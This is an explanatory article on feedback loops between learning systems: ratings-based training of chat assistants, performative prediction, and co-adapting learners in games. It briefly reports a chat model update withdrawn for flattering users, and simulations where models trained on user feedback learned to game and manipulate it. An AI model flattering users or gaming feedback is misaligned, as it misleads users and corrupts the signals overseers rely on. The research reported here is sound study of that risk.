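# How learning systems shape one another: feedback loops, co-adapting agents and human oversight

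## What does it mean for learning systems to shape one another?

Most machine learning methods assume that the learner does not affect the source of its data, even if that source changes over time. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) points out that this assumption fails once people act on a model's predictions and the results come back as training data. It fails more thoroughly when the people are learning too, or when the model's environment includes other models still in training. Research on such systems draws on control theory, game theory and machine learning. Below, a *component* is any part of a system that changes in response to what it receives, such as a model, a user, or a person who supervises an AI system.

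### An assistant and its users

When a developer trains a chat assistant on users' ratings, the assistant can help change the standard used to train its later versions. As people get used to the assistant, they come to expect more, and they may give a poor rating to an answer that would have pleased them a year earlier. The developer then trains the next version on those ratings.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that voters on Chatbot Arena raised their bar for an acceptable answer but did not change how they ranked the models. On this public website, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, then pick one, call a tie or mark both as bad. The study used 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage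 points a month, against a mean of 17.1%. It also rose by 1.90 points a month among votes by the same person, so changes in who voted cannot fully explain the increase. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end as at the start.

The reason it moved is less clear. Exposure to better AI is a reasonable guess, but Chen and colleagues had no record of which other AI systems a voter had tried. The quality of the models on the site also rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew over those months would fit too. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) gives the guess some indirect support. In its experiment, participants' performance on tasks with a model did not predict how their impression of it changed, but a one-standard-deviation rise in how far the model met their expectations was associated with a gain of about half a standard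 deviation in their impression.

The other half is training on what users say. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart emoji that users can attach to its chatbot's replies. Meta trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained the assistant to produce replies that the predictor scored highly, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. Optimizing too strongly for that score could also produce repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

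These two halves come from different platforms, so they make the full loop plausible but don't demonstrate it. OpenAI came close to describing one in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT‑4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, because the update flattered users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

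A *feedback loop* is a chain of influence in which a component's output later changes that component's own input. A system is a *closed loop* if it contains such a chain and an *open loop* otherwise. For example, if users grow harsher but nobody trains on their ratings, the system is an open loop because influence runs only from models to people. It is also an open loop if the developer trains once on an archive of old ratings and never collects new ones, because influence then runs only from people to the model.

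A feedback loop can exist even if only one thing in it learns. A lender that retrains its model only on the loans the model approved is in a loop with its own data, though the borrowers may not have changed. *Co-adaptation* is narrower because it requires two or more components to change over the same period, each in response to the others. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2025) reviews work on people learning alongside robots and software agents, and finds that researchers sometimes use "co-adaptation" and "co-learning" interchangeably. About 84% of the papers reviewed described adaptation on both sides, and 6% described adaptation on one side only.

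### Training by reward

In AI training, a *policy* is the rule, often a trained model, by which an agent chooses its actions. For a chat assistant, an action is a reply. Reinforcement learning improves a policy through trial and error. The policy produces responses to a prompt, each response receives a score, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

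People cannot score every output by hand, so in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), annotators judge a sample and developers train a *reward model* to reproduce their judgements. The policy then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Han and colleagues write that annotators are traditionally experts who follow written guidelines. Meta's scheme added ordinary users. This probably matters for feedback loops, because guidelines keep annotators' standards at least partly fixed, while users have nothing comparable.

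*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues more generally that existing methods for aligning AI treat people's preferences as fixed, and so may reward a system for shifting those preferences in ways people would not want. In simulations reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), models trained on user feedback learned to game it.

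### What adapts, and how fast

The obvious way to change an AI system is to update its weights, the numbers that training sets. Han and colleagues needed one to two days on 256 H100 processors for one iteration of reinforcement learning. Releases are less frequent. GPT‑4o received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in roughly its first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *Position* (2026) makes the case for continual reinforcement learning, arguing that leaving people to decide when a deployed policy changes wastes feedback the system already receives. If developers accept that argument, weights could start to change much faster.

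Stored context is quicker to change than weights. It is the text a system reads before it responds, such as standing instructions or notes from earlier conversations. When the GPT‑4o update went wrong, OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on a Sunday night, while the full return to the older version took around 24 hours. A system can also learn through context alone. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents with frozen weights that write down rules of the form "when a customer says this, do that" and merge new rules with older ones. Such an agent is a component in the full sense, although its weights never change.

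However, adding to a model's context affects it differently from changing its weights. A memory gives the model more to read, but *Deep Personalization* (2026) notes that it does not by itself change how the model interprets what it reads or when it decides to intervene. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes writing an event into memory from updating the policy that governs when an agent intervenes.

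Training data are a third place where change accumulates. Change here is counted in retraining rounds, because a model's outputs may enter the data every day but affect the model only when someone next retrains it. *Lost in Retraining* (2025) includes the extreme case, in which each round trains the model only on data produced by the previous round's model.

Human habits and standards seem to move over months. On Chatbot Arena, meeting a strong model in one comparison did not make a voter harsher in the next, so the drift that Chen and colleagues found looks like slow accumulation. Some things hardly move at all. *PRISM-X* (2026) went back in September 2025 to people whom researchers had first surveyed in November 2023. Daily use of language models among them had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, yet 92% agreed that their own 2023 statement of how AI should behave still reflected their preferences.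 (Agreeing with one's own old words is an easy test, so the true figure for stability may be lower.)

Whether one component can safely ignore changes in another depends on how fast each changes. When a developer changes a model's instructions overnight, users' habits have not had time to shift, so the developer can treat them as fixed for that change. A developer that retrains a model every few months on new ratings can't ignore changes in the raters, because they change over about the same period.

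### Where a loop can close

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort feedback loops by which stage of a decision-making process the decision affects. In the standard sequence, a person first comes up for a decision. The person has real characteristics that nobody can measure directly, so the system observes features that stand in for them. A model predicts an outcome from those features, and a person or program makes a decision based on the prediction. That decision can then affect any of the earlier stages.

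| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | A speech recogniser works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using it, and later data come mostly from native speakers |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | A news recommender shifts a reader's political opinion |
| Feature | What the system observes about the person | A borrower repays an approved loan and the credit score rises |
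| Outcome | The result that the model tries to predict | A lender charges a "risky" borrower more interest, which makes default more likely |
| Model | The data used to train or test the model | Police record crime only in the neighbourhoods they patrol on the software's advice |

Whether a loop exists depends on small details. The costlier loan closes a loop only if the lender later uses the default, for instance as training data. If new cases enter the training set regardless of what the model decided, there is no model loop, however often the developer retrains. Pagan and colleagues classify this as an open loop with memory.

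People may also respond strategically, which the paper calls an adversarial loop. A student who learns that a college considers test scores can become better prepared, which changes the individual, or drill for the test, which changes only the feature (the test score). Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that published work often doesn't clearly distinguish these two kinds of change.

Several loops can run at once, as they do with the assistant. Users' rising expectations form an individual loop, and users who leave in disappointment form a sampling loop. Ratings form a model loop because they exist only for the replies the assistant gave. This classification shows the path of influence but doesn't show whether the thing on that path is itself learning, which greatly affects how the system behaves over time.

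### Settling, running away and circling

We can treat one round of the whole system (collect data, train, deploy, let people respond) as a map from its current state to its next one. A *fixed point* is a state that the map leaves unchanged. It is *stable* if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) defines the end point of repeated retraining in this way. The paper belongs to performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they later receive. Feedback is *amplifying* if a disturbance returns around the loop with the same sign and adds to itself, and *damping* if it returns with the opposite sign.

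Two learners are enough to show how these ideas fit together. Let x and y be their errors, meaning their distances from a fixed point at zero. Left alone, each learner shrinks its error to 0.6 of its size at every step. Now let each also pass on a share k of its error to the other:

new x = 0.6x + ky

new y = 0.6y + kx

Adding the two lines shows that each step multiplies the sum x + y by 0.6 + k, and subtracting them shows that each step multiplies the difference x − y by 0.6 − k. The pair settles only if both factors are between −1 and 1, so a positive k must be below 0.4.

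Suppose the errors start at x = 1 and y = 0. At k = 0.3 the factors are 0.9 and 0.3, and both errors eventually approach zero, though slowly. After ten steps each is about 0.17, while a lone learner's error would be 0.006. At k = 0.5 the factors are 1.1 and 0.1. The first learner's error falls from 1 to 0.60 in the first step, which would look like improvement to anyone who checked only that step. It then rises to 0.61 and 0.67, and from there both errors grow by about 10% a step without limit.

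Suppose next that the signs differ, so that the second learner's error pushes the first up while the first's pushes the second down:

new x = 0.6x + ky

new y = 0.6y − kx

When we square both lines and add them, the cross terms cancel, so each step multiplies x² + y² by 0.36 + k². Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the fixed point by √(0.36 + k²) and turns the pair around that point. This factor is 0.78 at k = 0.5, so the errors spiral in, and 1.08 at k = 0.9, so they spiral out. The limit is now k = 0.8, so this pair still converges at a coupling of 0.5, which makes the same-sign pair diverge.

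If the first learner affects the second but the second does not affect the first, there is influence but no loop. At k = 0.9, the second learner's error rises to 0.90 and then 1.08 before converging to zero. It converges to zero for any k because the first learner's error keeps shrinking and nothing renews it. One-way influence can therefore cause a large temporary error in this system, but not one that grows without limit.

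In every version, each learner is stable on its own, and the instability comes from the coupling between them. Testing the learners separately would not reveal it, and neither one is obviously the cause.

Real systems are rarely linear, and their growth has limits. Pagan and colleagues stress that an amplifying loop can settle when its response saturates, and that damping feedback does not guarantee stability, as the outward spiral confirms. An amplifying loop can also settle in a linear system if the feedback is weak enough, as the same-sign pair does at k = 0.3, so their claim that amplifying feedback guarantees instability in linear systems is too strong.

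A stable state can also be a bad one. In one of their simulations, a platform has 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size. Users who do not get a recommendation leave, and each newcomer is more likely to belong to whichever group is larger at the time. The group with less interest in the recommended item fell from 504 members to 89 after 10,000 steps and stayed there. In another simulation, feedback from observed clicks corrected a system that had underestimated one group's interest.

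The two learners in the example have errors but no aims. A *game* is a situation in which several participants each choose something, and each one's result depends on what the others choose. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are at a Nash equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right. Learning may or may not lead participants to an equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats learning rules in games as maps of the kind above, which may settle or cycle. In a cycle, the learners' scores can stay flat while their policies keep changing, so training appears to have finished when it has not.

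## When does a model that changes its own data settle down?

The simplest closed loop has one learner, a model that its developer retrains on data the model has influenced. Even if people always react to the model in the same way, it can settle, diverge or alternate forever. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the theory of this case.

### The distribution map

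Ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a *distribution map* D, which assigns a distribution D(θ) to each model, where θ is the model's parameters, or weights. D(θ) describes the people and outcomes that a developer would observe after deploying the model. The developer usually doesn't know the map and sees only data from models it has already deployed.

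The map does not change over time, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same distribution. This is a strong assumption, because a fixed map cannot represent cases like Chatbot Arena, where voters became harsher towards models whose versions never changed.

The map's *sensitivity*, ε, measures the strength of the feedback. If two models are a distance d apart, the data distributions they produce are at most εd apart. When ε = 0, the model has no effect on its data. The distance between distributions here is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data must move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if every outcome rises by 0.3, the distribution has moved by 0.3.

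In *repeated retraining*, the developer deploys a model, collects data from the distribution it induces, and trains the next model to have the lowest average loss on those data. (A loss is a number for how bad a prediction was.)

### Stable models and optimal models

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that results from deploying the first one. Retraining on that data would then return the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when we evaluate each model on the data that would result from deploying that model, rather than evaluating them all on the same data.

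Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal models can differ. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so the prediction changes the coin's bias. Under squared error, the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2, and take a coin with X = 1. The stable model has θ = 0.25 and predicts a 75% chance of heads, which is how often heads come up. The optimal model has θ = 0.33 and predicts 83%, but heads come up only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

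"Optimal" therefore means a low loss for whoever deploys the model, and one way to lower it is to make people more predictable. This is close to the earlier worry that training may reward an AI system for shifting people's preferences. A developer who only retrains the model doesn't pursue this gain, because they take each round's data as given. In this respect, retraining worries me less than directly optimising the whole loop.

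### Why weak feedback settles

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires the loss to be *γ-strongly convex*, which means it curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. The loss must also be *β-smooth*, which means its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or the data. If ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining converges from any starting point to a single performatively stable model.

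To see why, take two models a distance d apart.

1. Their data distributions differ by at most εd, by the definition of sensitivity.
2. By smoothness, the slope of the average loss at any given model differs by at most βεd between the two distributions.
3. At the best model for the first distribution, the slope is zero on that distribution. On the second distribution, the slope there is therefore at most βεd.
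4. Strong convexity makes the slope grow by at least γ per unit of distance from the minimum. The best model for the second distribution must therefore lie within βεd/γ, or ρd.

So if two models are d apart, they are at most ρd apart after retraining. A map that shrinks every distance in this way is a *contraction*, and applying it repeatedly leads to one fixed point.

Convergence can still be slow. If each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by exactly ρ, a hundredfold reduction takes 7 rounds at ρ = 0.5 and 90 rounds at ρ = 0.95. A developer that retrains every three months would need more than 22 years to complete 90 rounds, and the population will surely have changed for other reasons by then.

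The conditions also matter more than they do in ordinary machine learning. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature. Retraining then makes θ alternate between 1 and −1 for any nonzero sensitivity, however small.

A one-number model shows both sides of the threshold. Let the model predict the same number θ for everyone, and let the mean outcome be 1 + εθ. The best prediction under squared loss is the mean, so retraining gives:

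new θ = 1 + εθ

For squared loss, β equals γ, so ρ equals ε. At ε = 0.5, a model that starts at 0 moves to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and converges to 2. At ε = 1.2, the equation θ = 1 + 1.2θ still has a solution, θ = −5, and a model that predicts −5 is performatively stable because it induces a mean outcome of −5. But each round of retraining multiplies the distance from −5 by 1.2. A model that starts at −4.9 moves to −4.88 and then −4.856, and one that starts at 0 moves to 1, 2.2 and 3.64.

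The name "performatively stable" is therefore a little misleading, because the model only has to be a fixed point of retraining. Retraining may not return to it after a small disturbance. If the spread of outcomes around their mean is constant, −5 is also the performatively optimal model here, so retraining moves away from the best model.

### When feedback is strong

Sometimes no fixed point exists. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, θ is a forecast between 0 and 1, scored by squared loss. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. We could think of θ as a predicted risk, with somebody stepping in to prevent the event whenever the risk looks high enough. After a forecast of 0 the event happens, so retraining gives 1; the event is then prevented, and retraining gives 0 again. The forecasts alternate forever, and none is performatively stable. The optimal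 forecast is ½, with a loss of ¼.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, argue that such jumps are common because decision-makers often act on a cutoff. They cite Wisconsin schools, where pupils' chances of graduating jump at a cutoff. However, a jump in one person's outcome need not cause a jump in the distribution map. If people's scores are spread out, a small change in the model moves only a few of them across the cutoff, so the data as a whole change smoothly.

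*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) makes this precise with a lending example. Applicants who score above a cutoff get a loan, and getting a loan changes their chance of repaying by λ. If the density of applicants never exceeds B, the sensitivity is at most λB, so with λ = 0.1 and B = 3 the bound is 0.3. Endless alternation requires many people to cross the cutoff together, which might happen if a model gave a large group the same score.

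A stable model exists if the map is continuous, the loss is convex and the parameters are bounded, but it can be hard to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that once ρ is slightly above 1, computing even an approximately stable model is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD. This holds even with squared loss and data that shift linearly with the model. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general way to find it. The standard example is computing a Nash equilibrium.

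The proof converts other problems into retraining problems. For any function T whose fixed point is hard to find, it constructs a population whose mean outcome is (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ) for some small λ, so outcomes mostly match the model's prediction θ, with a small contribution from T. The sensitivity is then barely above 1, but the stable models are exactly the fixed points of T, so a fast method for finding stable models would also find a fixed point of T quickly.

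A small λ hides T better but also requires a more precise answer, so how far ρ must exceed 1 before the problem becomes hard depends on the precision wanted. For precision δ, the hardness begins when ρ is about 1 plus a multiple of δ, while an efficient algorithm exists if ρ exceeds 1 by no more than about δ⁴. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that a developer who can learn about the population only by deploying models and retraining may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

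These are worst-case results. Unless widely held assumptions about computation are wrong, no method can efficiently find a stable point for every population when there are many parameters, but we can't infer from this how often real populations are that difficult. The one-number example at ε = 1.2 is easy, because a developer who knows that the response is linear can deploy two models, draw a line through the two mean outcomes and solve for the stable point, −5.

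A developer could instead force ρ below 1 by penalizing large parameters, which increases γ. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) applies this idea to models that can fit curved relationships. With its method, retraining converges if εC is below 1, where ε is a sensitivity based on prediction errors and C is the weight the developer puts on fitting the data.

The penalty can also make retraining settle on an inaccurate model. When ε = 1.2, as before, and a penalty pulls θ towards zero half as strongly as the data pull it towards their mean, retraining multiplies distances by 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 and converges to θ = 3.33. The mean outcome there is 5, so the model stays wrong by 1.67. The accurate fixed point at −5 no longer exists. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularisation can remove the meaningful equilibria in this way.

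### Mixing past models

Farina and Perdomo avoid the hardness result by not requiring a single model. Their theorem uses a *no-regret learner*. A learner's *regret* is the total amount by which its loss exceeds that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, and a no-regret learner's average regret approaches zero over time, whatever data arrive.

Retraining on all the data so far qualifies if the loss is strongly convex and its slope is bounded, but retraining on the latest data alone does not. In the cutoff example, the latter produces forecasts that alternate between 0 and 1 and a loss of 1 in every round, while a constant forecast of ½ would have lost only ¼ per round on the same outcomes.

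Suppose such a learner runs for T rounds and the developer keeps all T models, then picks one uniformly at random for each new person. This *mixture* is performatively stable up to an error of regret/T, meaning that no single model would do better than the mixture by more than that amount on the data the mixture induces. The theorem requires a bounded loss but no condition on the distribution map, so it covers cutoffs and strong feedback.

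The proof compares the mixture with an arbitrary fixed rival model. The mixture's expected disadvantage is the average, over rounds, of the deployed model's expected loss minus the rival's, both measured on the distribution that the deployed model induced. The learner sees only a sample from that distribution, but it chooses its model before the sample arrives, so the difference in loss on the sample is an unbiased estimate of the expected difference. The mixture's expected disadvantage therefore equals the expected value of the average difference on the samples, and that average is at most regret/T by definition.

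This argument holds however people respond to the model. A no-regret guarantee holds even against an adversary who sees the model before choosing the data, and a population that reacts to the model can be no worse than that adversary.

The error shrinks roughly as (log T)/T for retraining on all past data, and as 1/√T for gradient descent on losses that are convex but not strongly convex. Gradient descent changes the parameters a little at a time in the direction that reduces the loss. Large neural networks generally have non-convex losses, so these rates don't directly apply to a chat assistant.

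The hardness result concerns single models, so the theorem doesn't contradict it. A follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), shows that a stable mixture can be converted into one stable model if, as the early theorems assumed, the loss is well-conditioned and similar predictions induce similar data.

### What a stable mixture still allows

The guarantee covers the *time average*, meaning all the models so far taken together, but not the *last iterate*, the model in use now. If regret grows like √T, it can be around 100 after 10,000 rounds. About 100 of the deployed models could then each have done worse than the best fixed model by a full unit of loss, and the current model could be one of them. A developer that always deploys its newest model therefore has no guarantee about that model. In games, learners can keep circling even when their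 time average behaves well.

Outcomes can also keep fluctuating after the model has nearly stopped changing. In the cutoff example, retraining on all past data from a start at 0 gives forecasts of 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7 and so on, which approach the optimal ½. But a forecast of ½ prevents the event and a forecast of 3/7 does not, so the event happens in every other round. The mixture is stable because ½ is right on average, but outcomes for the people involved keep changing.

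A stable model can also be a bad one. In the one-number example at ε = 1.2, if θ is restricted to the range from −10 to 10, retraining from 0 raises θ until it reaches 10 in the seventh round. The mean outcome there is 13, and the closest permitted prediction is 10, so further retraining leaves the model unchanged. It is performatively stable, but its loss on its own data is the highest of any model in the range. Retraining on all past data also ends at 10, but takes about 160 rounds to reach it, and data from models at 10 gradually makes up more of the mixture.

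Farina and Perdomo suggest that their theorem helps explain why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback. This seems to claim too much, because in the example above runaway feedback drives the model to a limit, and the result still counts as stable under the theorem.

Even when feedback is weak, retraining can converge to the worst possible model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case where that model is also the only stable one. For a similar example, suppose a shop stocks an amount θ of a new product, between 0 and 1, and demand is 0.7θ because people buy what they see. Profit is stock times demand, minus a cost of θ²/2. A manager who treats last month's demand as fixed will set the new θ to 0.7 times the old one, so over time stock and demand both shrink to zero. Zero is stable because with no demand there is no reason to stock anything.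 But since demand depends on stock, the true profit is 0.7θ² − 0.5θ² = 0.2θ², which is lowest at θ = 0 and highest at θ = 1.

Here ρ is 0.7, so the convergence theorem applies. In this family of examples, the problem arises whenever ρ lies between ½ and 1. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L measures how fast the loss can change with the data. For the shop, this bound is 1.4, which is larger than the whole range of θ, so it doesn't limit how far apart the two models can be.

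To find the optimal model, a developer has to anticipate how people will respond. Miller and colleagues propose estimating the distribution map and then choosing the model with the lowest predicted loss on the data it would produce. They prove that this loss is convex, and so has no misleading local minima, if ε is at most γ/2β and the map meets a further condition on how it blends the data of different models. Without such structure, even a local optimum can be hard to find, as Anagnostides and colleagues show for the case where people alter their features to get a better decision.

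Farina and Perdomo also drop the assumption that the map is fixed. Even when the data depend on the whole history of deployed models, a no-regret learner does about as well on average as the best single model would have done on the same data. This result covers users whose expectations rise, but it only compares how well different models would have pleased those users with their expectations already raised. It doesn't show whether different early models would have led to less demanding users.

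### Several predictors at once

Several models often influence the same people. For example, commute times depend on the advice of every navigation app. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to this case. At a performatively stable equilibrium, each predictor's model is the best one for the data that all the models together induce. At a Nash equilibrium, each predictor also accounts for how its own model changes the data. Narang and colleagues call the Nash equilibrium arguably more informative, but it can be found efficiently only under stronger conditions.

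Each predictor i has its own ρᵢ = εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ, where εᵢ measures how strongly its data respond to a change in the models taken together. Farina and Perdomo give the condition of Narang and colleagues for retraining to converge as:

√(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₙ²) < 1

The reason is similar to the one for a single model. If the whole set of models moves a distance d, each predictor's next model moves by at most ρᵢd. Combining these movements by Pythagoras's theorem gives the square root above, and the whole set contracts only if this root is below 1. If all the ρᵢ are equal, each must be below 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four predictors and 0.1 for a hundred.

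Suppose the mean outcome is 1 plus 0.4 times the sum of all predictions, and every predictor retrains on it. One predictor alone converges to 1.67. Two converge to 5 each. With three, the fixed point is −5 and retraining moves the predictions away from it, although each predictor would converge alone.

But adding predictors destabilises this system only because each one adds to the total influence on the outcome. If the mean outcome were 1 plus 0.4 times the *average* prediction, retraining would converge at the same rate with any number of predictors. So ten apps that split a fixed group of users may be as stable as one app that serves them all.

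The size of each update matters too. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study several agents that try to predict the same outcome. They identify conditions under which the agents converge to an optimal state from any starting point. If the agents update too aggressively, the system can become unstable and eventually chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to very different paths even though no step is random. Developers can choose smaller updates even if they can't change how people respond.

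The mixture theorem holds without the joint condition. If every predictor is a no-regret learner, the uniform mixture over their shared history is performatively stable, regardless of how many predictors there are or how strongly they influence the data. Each predictor's error depends only on its own regret.

The mixture consists of whole rounds, so to deploy it, all the predictors would have to draw the same past round and use their models from that round. If competing companies each drew a past model independently, they would produce combinations that never occurred, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't rule out chaos from one round to the next, because it concerns only the average over the history.

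### Uncertainty estimates at an equilibrium

Many applications need to know how uncertain a prediction is. *Conformal prediction* expresses this uncertainty as a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It calibrates these sets on held-out data, and the guarantee depends on new cases coming from the same distribution. Mahrous and Di Pietro ask when the guarantee can hold at a performatively stable model, the one that repeated retraining would eventually reach.

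They also find a threshold at 1, but for L rather than ρ. L is their measure of sensitivity, the largest change in the probability of any event per unit of change in the model. If L is 1 or more, any method that guarantees the chosen coverage in every such environment with a finite amount of data must sometimes give the useless answer that anything is possible.

The proof compares two populations. In one, the probability of an event is always slightly above the model's forecast, and in the other it is always slightly below. Retraining drives the forecast almost to 1 in the first population and almost to 0 in the second. Yet the two populations look nearly the same under any one deployed model, and for any fixed amount of data, the gap can be small enough that the data can't distinguish them. A set that has to contain the equilibrium forecast for either population must therefore include both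 values.

If L is below 1, the guarantee is possible but requires about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much at L = 0.5, about 11 times at 0.7 and 100 times at 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend retraining until the model is close to equilibrium and only then calibrating on fresh data. If the model is within δ of the equilibrium, coverage at the equilibrium falls short by at most Lδ.

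This extra penalty arises because the guarantee covers a model that the developer hasn't reached yet. If the developer stops retraining and calibrates on fresh data from the deployed model, the usual guarantee holds for that model's own data, whatever the value of L. This assumes that the uncertainty estimates don't themselves change how people behave.

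## Why can several learners keep moving even though each is improving?

Retraining a model can fail to settle because changing the model also changes its data. Several learners can keep changing even if everything outside them stays the same, because each one's improvement alters what would count as an improvement for the others.

A single learner that follows gradient descent on a fixed loss can't cycle if its steps are small enough. If the slope of the loss is g and the step size is η, each step lowers the loss by about ηg². The loss keeps falling until the slope reaches zero, so the learner can't return to an earlier point, where the loss was higher. A quantity that falls at every step is called a *Lyapunov function*.

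When two learners each have their own loss, a step that would lower one learner's loss if the other stayed still may not lower it when both move. The second learner's step may raise the first's loss by more than the first's own step lowered it. In general, no single quantity falls at every step, so the pair can return to where it began.

The same difference appears in the second derivatives, which measure how the slope that learner A follows changes with B's parameter and how B's slope changes with A's. If both slopes come from one loss, these two derivatives are equal, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. If the slopes come from different losses, the derivatives can differ, and the mismatch adds a rotation to the motion.

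Each learner therefore faces a *non-stationary* environment, in which the same action earns different rewards at different times. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes how this affects reinforcement learning. Agents often retrain on stored experience, but the opponents that produced it have since changed. More data doesn't solve the problem, because the value the agent is trying to estimate also changes. Some developers train each agent with an evaluator that sees every agent's actions. This improves the estimates, but the other agents keep changing.

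### A game that spirals outwards

Suppose one player chooses x to make the product xy small, and another chooses y to make it large. The only Nash equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps at the same moment, the updates are:

new x = x − ηy

new y = y + ηx

With y held fixed, the first player's step lowers the product by ηy². With x held fixed, the second player's step raises it by ηx². Each player is therefore improving by its own measure at every step (unless the other's number happens to be zero). But if we square both lines and add them, the cross terms cancel and leave:

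(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

At η = 0.1, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% a step. After 1,000 steps, the players have circled the equilibrium about 16 times and are 145 times as far from it as when they started. A smaller step size slows this growth but doesn't stop it. At η = 0.01, the same 16 turns take 10,000 steps, and the distance grows by 65%. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players circle forever at a constant distance.

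The order of the updates matters too. If the players take turns, so that the second uses the new x, their distance from the equilibrium in this game stops growing, but they keep circling it. They follow a fixed ellipse because x² + y² − ηxy stays exactly constant, and at η = 0.1 their distance from the equilibrium varies by only about 5%.

### Averages that converge while play does not

*Fictitious play* is one of the oldest learning rules in game theory. In each round, a player chooses the best response to the record of all the other player's past moves. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a point from the opponent if the sides match and loses one if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

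Suppose each player begins with a slight belief that the other favours heads. The matcher shows heads and the opponent shows tails. The matcher's record of the opponent's play now leans towards tails, so it switches, and the opponent eventually switches in response. The matcher plays 1 head, 5 tails, 9 heads, 13 tails, 17 heads and so on. Its overall share of heads at the end of each run is 100%, 17%, 67%, 36% and 60%, and this share converges to 50%. Each run is four rounds longer than the one before, but the total grows faster, so each new run makes up a smaller fraction of all rounds played.

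The play itself never comes to resemble the equilibrium. Near round 20,000, the matcher shows the same side about 400 times in a row, and anyone who noticed the streak could win nearly all of those rounds. The opponent doesn't detect it because it gives every past round equal weight.

A more general argument covers no-regret learners in any two-player *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the first player earned an average of *a* per round and the second earned −*a*. With the best fixed choice in hindsight, they would have earned *a* + r₁ and −*a* + r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are their average regrets. These amounts are also the most that each could earn against the other's average strategy. The players' payoffs always sum to zero, so the gains that each could make by abandoning their own average strategy add up to r₁ + r₂, which approaches zero. Cai, Luo and colleagues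 (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, prove the same for networks of two-player games in which all the payoffs sum to zero.

The learners must be no-regret, and learners that take gradient steps of a fixed size η in the xy game are not. The average of x over T steps equals the total change in y divided by ηT, so once y spirals away, the average does too. If the learners instead set η to 1/√T, their distance from equilibrium grows by only about 65% over the run, and the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

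*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* shows how easily a developer could miss this movement. In its example, two learners played rock-paper-scissors from a start near the equilibrium. Both used *multiplicative weights*, a no-regret rule (with a suitable step size) that shifts probability towards actions that have earned more. After 2,000 steps, the first player's probability of choosing rock had drifted from 0.40 to 0.14, while its score against its opponent stayed at zero. A better measure is *exploitability*, which is how much a best-responding opponent could win against the current policy. Measuring it takes more computation because it requires finding that best response.

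### Cycles and chaos

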